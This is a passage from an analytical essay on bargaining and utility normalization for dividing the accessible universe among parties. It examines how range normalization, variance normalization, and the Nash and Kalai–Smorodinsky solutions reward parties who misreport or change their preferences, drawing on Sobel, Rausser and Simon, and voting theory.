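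If we set Alice's and Bob's scales using ordinary outcomes, such as a little more or less of the resources, they get the same utility from resources, and Alice's wish about the stars no longer distorts that comparison. But if an AI can make the number of stars odd, doing so is worth nine times as much to Alice as all the resources are to Bob. Her wish could then outweigh the interests of eight people like Bob who would each lose everything. Scaling by ordinary outcomes therefore counts enormous ambitions in full, whereas scaling by the best outcome reduces the influence of the parties who hold them.

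### Using the Nash solution instead

The Nash solution doesn't require choosing either kind of scale, and in the example with 8 billion people it gave substantial shares to both kinds of people. It is also unaffected by some facts that change a party's ideal, such as the obstacle that kept B from using more than half of the universe.

But L's Nash share depends on the total amount of resources. With a million units, the Nash solution gives L 8.1%, because at that point moving a small amount to L raises L's utility by the same percentage as it lowers A's. With a trillion units, an 8.1% share would give L more than twice as much utility, so moving the same small fraction of the total to L would raise its utility by less than half as large a percentage. A would still lose the same percentage, so the Nash solution gives L only 3.9%.

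A and L can bargain before they know the size of the accessible universe by applying the Nash solution to plans that cover every possible size. Suppose the size is equally likely to be a million units or a trillion. L then gets all of the smaller universe and 2.6% of the larger one. A loses almost nothing by giving up the smaller universe, because a million units is tiny compared with what A stands to gain from the larger one. Both have higher expected utilities than if they waited to learn the size before bargaining.

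The parties need probabilities for the different sizes to calculate that plan. If they were certain of the larger universe, L's share of it would be 3.9%. So even under the Nash solution, the division can depend on the probability they assign to a universe they may never find themselves in.

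## Whether a party gains by exaggerating or changing its preferences

All the calculations so far assume that we know each party's true utility function. Pivato makes the same assumption in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* and acknowledges that it is false.

A party might misreport its preferences when a mediator asks for them, or it might change its values before the bargain starts so that an honest report gets it more. If an AI reads everyone's values directly, only changing them can work. But judged by its original preferences, whatever a party could gain by pretending to have other preferences, it could also gain by acquiring them. We can therefore work out which misreports benefit a party, and then ask what changes when it actually holds the preferences it reports.

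The simplest lie is for a party to multiply all its utilities by a positive constant, which gains it nothing under any normalization or scale-invariant solution. But Pivato calls scale invariance a "weak form of 'nonmanipulability'", since it rules out only this kind of lie. The forum post *Best utility normalisation method to date?* lists as desirable the stronger property that any agent should want to submit its true utility function, but leaves open whether its own method has that property.

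### Range normalization rewards all-or-nothing claims

In the running example, A's normalized utility equals its share of the accessible universe. If both parties are honest, maximizing the sum of normalized utilities gives B 25%. Suppose B instead claims to value only shares of 99% or more, so its reported utility is 1 for those divisions and 0 for all others. Giving B 99% then totals 1.01, with 1 from B and 0.01 from A. Giving A everything totals 1, and no other division reaches 1.01, so B gets 99%.

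A higher score always helps an outcome win. B should therefore give the maximum score to the outcome it is aiming for and to anything better, and zero to everything else. Giving an intermediate score to getting a quarter of the universe would only make B more likely to end up with a quarter.

All-or-nothing reports are also best for a party that knows nothing about the others. Raising an outcome's score makes it more likely to beat a randomly chosen alternative, which helps B if the outcome is better than average and hurts B if it is worse. If every division counts equally, B's average utility is 0.67, which it reaches at a 44% share, so B should report 1 for any larger share and 0 for any smaller one. In elections, this strategy turns range voting into approval voting, where voters accept or reject each candidate. In small elections, however, a voter with partial knowledge of the other votes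 can do best by giving a candidate a score in the middle.

If A misreports its preferences as B did, the only divisions with a reported total above 0 are those that give one party at least 99%, and they all tie. A coin toss between 99% for A and 99% for B gives A an expected utility of 0.5 and B 0.55. An equal division would give A the same 0.5 and B 0.71, but its reported total is now 0.

In *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, Sobel (1998) studied what happens when every party may misreport its preferences. His parties divide several goods, and each must report a utility function that rises with the amount it gets and never has increasing returns. This requirement rules out B's claim that its utility jumps at 99%, but it barely protects A. B can say that its utility rises in a straight line up to 99% of the universe and then almost stops rising. Each galaxy below that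 point adds about 1% more to B's normalized utility than it would to A's, so B still gets 99%.

A can respond by claiming to need only 98%, which makes each galaxy count for slightly more when A gets it, so A receives 98%. B can then claim to need only 97%. The undercutting stops when the claims reach half. If B claims to need exactly half, A can get the other half by making the same claim, and no permitted report would get A more.

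Sobel's general result has the same form. If the parties had equal budgets and bought goods in a market according to their true preferences, the resulting allocation would always be an equilibrium of the misreporting game, meaning that no party could gain by changing only its own report. Under some further conditions, there are no other equilibria unless parties randomize their reports. With a single good, equal budgets buy equal shares, so B gets 50% instead of the 25% it would get if both parties reported honestly. This allocation depends only on how each party ranks the bundles it could buy, so the strength of preference that relative utilitarianism was supposed to add up no longer affects the result.

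### Whether variance normalization makes honesty the best policy

Variance normalization seems to remove the reward for exaggeration. If a party reports more extreme utilities, its standard deviation increases, and dividing by a larger standard deviation shrinks those utilities. One claim in its favour is that parties do best by reporting their preferences honestly, provided everyone agrees about which outcomes are likely.

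If normalization fixes the standard deviation of each party's report, a party with a tiny weight that knows nothing about the others can expect to gain the most by reporting honestly. This follows from the assumptions behind the voting-power argument in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. Under those assumptions, a party's expected gain from a report is proportional to the covariance between the report and its true utility, which measures how closely the two rise and fall together. Of all reports with the same standard deviation, the honest one has the largest covariance with the true utility.

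The running example doesn't meet those assumptions. With every division counted equally, an honest B gets 37.5%. If B claims to value only a share of 99% or more, just 1% of divisions satisfy it, so the standard deviation of its reported utility is only 0.0995. After dividing by that number, B's reported utility is 10.05 units higher for those divisions than for any others. A's normalized utility has a range of only 3.46 units, so B gets 99%, as it did under range normalization. A more modest lie would fail. If B claimed to value only a share of 75% or more, getting that share would raise its reported utility by 2.31 units but lower A's by 2.60, so A would get everything.

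A and B agree on the measure here, but the assumption that it describes what is likely to happen is false. It gives a share of 99% or more a probability of 1%, but B knows A's preferences and can make that result certain. We could try using the parties' actual forecast as the measure, but a measure concentrated around almost any division tends to select that division, so the forecast could be self-fulfilling.

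Giving B less weight doesn't help much either. If A's utility counted 1,000 times as much as B's, B could still win by claiming to value only shares that leave A at most one part in 13 million of the universe. Under range normalization with the same weights, B could get at most a tenth of one percent of the universe by making an all-or-nothing claim.

This fits the objections of the voting theorist Jameson Quinn, which we know only second hand and without the full reasoning. Quinn says that real voters disagree about which results are likely, and that the dishonesty this method encourages is especially harmful. The covariance argument shows why beliefs matter. If B thinks an outcome is ten times as likely as the measure implies, its best report puts that outcome ten times as far from the average as an honest report would.

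The other doubt is whether honesty is the right test, since what matters is how good the chosen outcomes are. Range normalization may do better by that measure. When everyone exaggerates, it turns into approval voting, which works fairly well. Under variance normalization, the more extreme claim always wins, so the contest never settles. If B claims to value only 99% or more, A can win by claiming to value only 99.9% or more, and B can then go further.

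### Feigning boldness under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions

B's 99% claim leaves it worse off under both of these solutions if lotteries are available. The only way to give both parties a substantial gain is then a lottery that gives either 99% to B or everything to A. The Nash solution gives B its 99% with a probability of 50.5%, which is worth 0.50 by B's true utility function. The 33.3% that B would get by being honest is worth 0.58. Without lotteries, the lie would succeed, because the product of the parties' gains would be zero for every division that gives B less than 99%.

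B does gain from a less dramatic lie. If B claims that every galaxy is worth the same to it, the parties appear to have identical preferences and each gets half. The table shows B's percentage share when A is honest.

| B's claim | Range-normalized sum | Variance-normalized sum | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 25.0 | 37.5 | 38.2 | 33.3 |
| Only a share of 99% or more has value | 99 | 99 | 50.3% chance of 99 | 50.5% chance of 99 |
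| Every galaxy is worth the same | Any share | Any share | 50 | 50 |
| Every galaxy is worth the same up to 99%, and the rest are worth nothing | 99 | 99 | 49.7 | 50 |

Scale invariance stops B from gaining by multiplying its utilities by a constant, but not by changing the shape of its utility function. A straight line and a square root represent different preferences, and no rescaling turns one into the other. B's gain is limited because A is guaranteed at least half of its greatest possible gain under either solution. As long as B can lie only about how it values its own share, A keeps half of the universe on average.

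B takes a small risk by claiming to value every galaxy equally. The claim implies that B is indifferent between a coin toss for the whole universe and getting half of it for certain, so a mediator might choose the toss, which B actually likes less than the share it would get by reporting honestly. B can avoid this by claiming very slightly diminishing returns. If it reports a utility equal to its share raised to the power 0.99, the Nash solution gives it 49.7% for certain.

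A party can gain by seeming less risk-averse than it is. According to *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016), Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that a party does better against a more risk-averse opponent under both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. Under the Nash solution, the more risk-averse party gets less because a few extra galaxies raise its utility by a smaller percentage. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives each party the same fraction of its ideal utility, and a more risk-averse party needs fewer galaxies to reach that fraction, so it gets fewer.

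Rausser and Simon show that the result is fragile, because a bargainer can be more cautious about nearly every gamble and still be tougher. The Nash solution depends on a party's attitude to gambles that could end in breakdown or something almost as bad. Suppose B claims to value every galaxy equally up to half of the universe and to have no use for more. A party with those preferences would never risk its half to win the rest, whereas the real B sometimes would. The Nash solution still gives B 50%, but Kalai–Smorodinsky gives it only 33.3%, less than it would get by being honest.

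In Nash's model, attitudes to risk affect the division even when the agreement itself involves no risk. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, find this hard to interpret, since any risk of breakdown lies outside the model. They replace expected utility with Menahem Yaari's theory, which separates caution about risk from diminishing returns. When two risk-averse parties divide money under that theory, the Nash division no longer changes if one becomes more cautious. B's gain from pretending to be less cautious therefore depends on using one curve to represent both how it feels about gambles and how much it values additional galaxies.

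Appearing risk averse can even help a party when an agreement might leave it worse off than disagreement. Roth and Rothblum (1982) considered such agreements in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*. Suppose a joint project succeeds half the time, yielding 4 units for A and B to divide, and B loses 1 unit when it fails. If both value every unit equally, the Nash solution gives B 2.5 of the 4 units. If B instead starts with 1 unit and its utility is the square root of what it holds, the solution gives B 3.49, because B needs 3 to break even in expected utility. B would then want to seem risk averse. Osborne reached a similar conclusion from a model of bargaining as a war of attrition, in which a party may want to look more risk averse than it is.

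Voting theory suggests that we shouldn't expect to find a rule that never rewards a party for misreporting its preferences. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, essentially every reasonable method of choosing a winner from rankings sometimes rewards a lie. Halpern, Li and Procaccia (2023), in *Strategyproof Voting under Correlated Beliefs*, relax the requirement so that honesty only has to be best given what a voter believes about the others. The impossibility remains if voters think the other rankings are independent draws from a fixed distribution, so the paper studies voters who expect the rankings to be correlated.

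A mediator can ensure that no party gains by misreporting its preferences by picking a party at random and giving it whatever it likes best, but this ignores most of what the parties report. In the running example, a coin toss would decide which party gets the whole universe. This is no better for A than an equal division, and it is worse for B.

### When a party changes its values instead of lying

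An AI that reads values directly would see that B still likes a quarter of the universe half as much as the whole. To get 99% from a range-normalized sum, B would have to actually stop valuing any smaller share. This change would be worth making by B's original values, because it would raise B's utility on that scale from 0.5 to 0.995. For people, the equivalent would be to cultivate black-and-white views or raise their children to hold them.

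Changing one's values is riskier than lying about them. If A and B both exaggerate and end up facing a coin toss for the universe, they can drop their false claims and divide it equally. But if both have really come to value only getting all of it, an equal division is worthless to them, and neither has any reason to return to its old values.

A party can also have a reason to stop caring about the others, even by the values it started with. Suppose A and B each value their own share of the universe in proportion to its size, and B also values each galaxy A gets half as much as one of its own. The Nash solution then gives A everything, which is worth 0.5 to B. If B first stops caring about A, they split the universe equally, which is worth 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 by B's original values.

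B would gain even more by becoming spiteful. If B comes to dislike each galaxy A gets as much as it likes each of its own, it will prefer no agreement to one that gives A more than half. That halves A's greatest possible gain, and both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions then give B 75% of the galaxies. If B can lie about its preferences, pretending to be spiteful gets it the same share. A rule could prevent this by counting only what each party wants for itself, but it would also ignore sincere concern for others.

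An AI could instead use the values people held before anyone knew which rule it would apply. If it works from extrapolated wishes, as Yudkowsky proposed, it might also undo changes that people made only to gain an advantage. It would have to tell those apart from sincere changes of mind, which is hard because someone who has successfully become an absolutist will honestly say they want to stay one.
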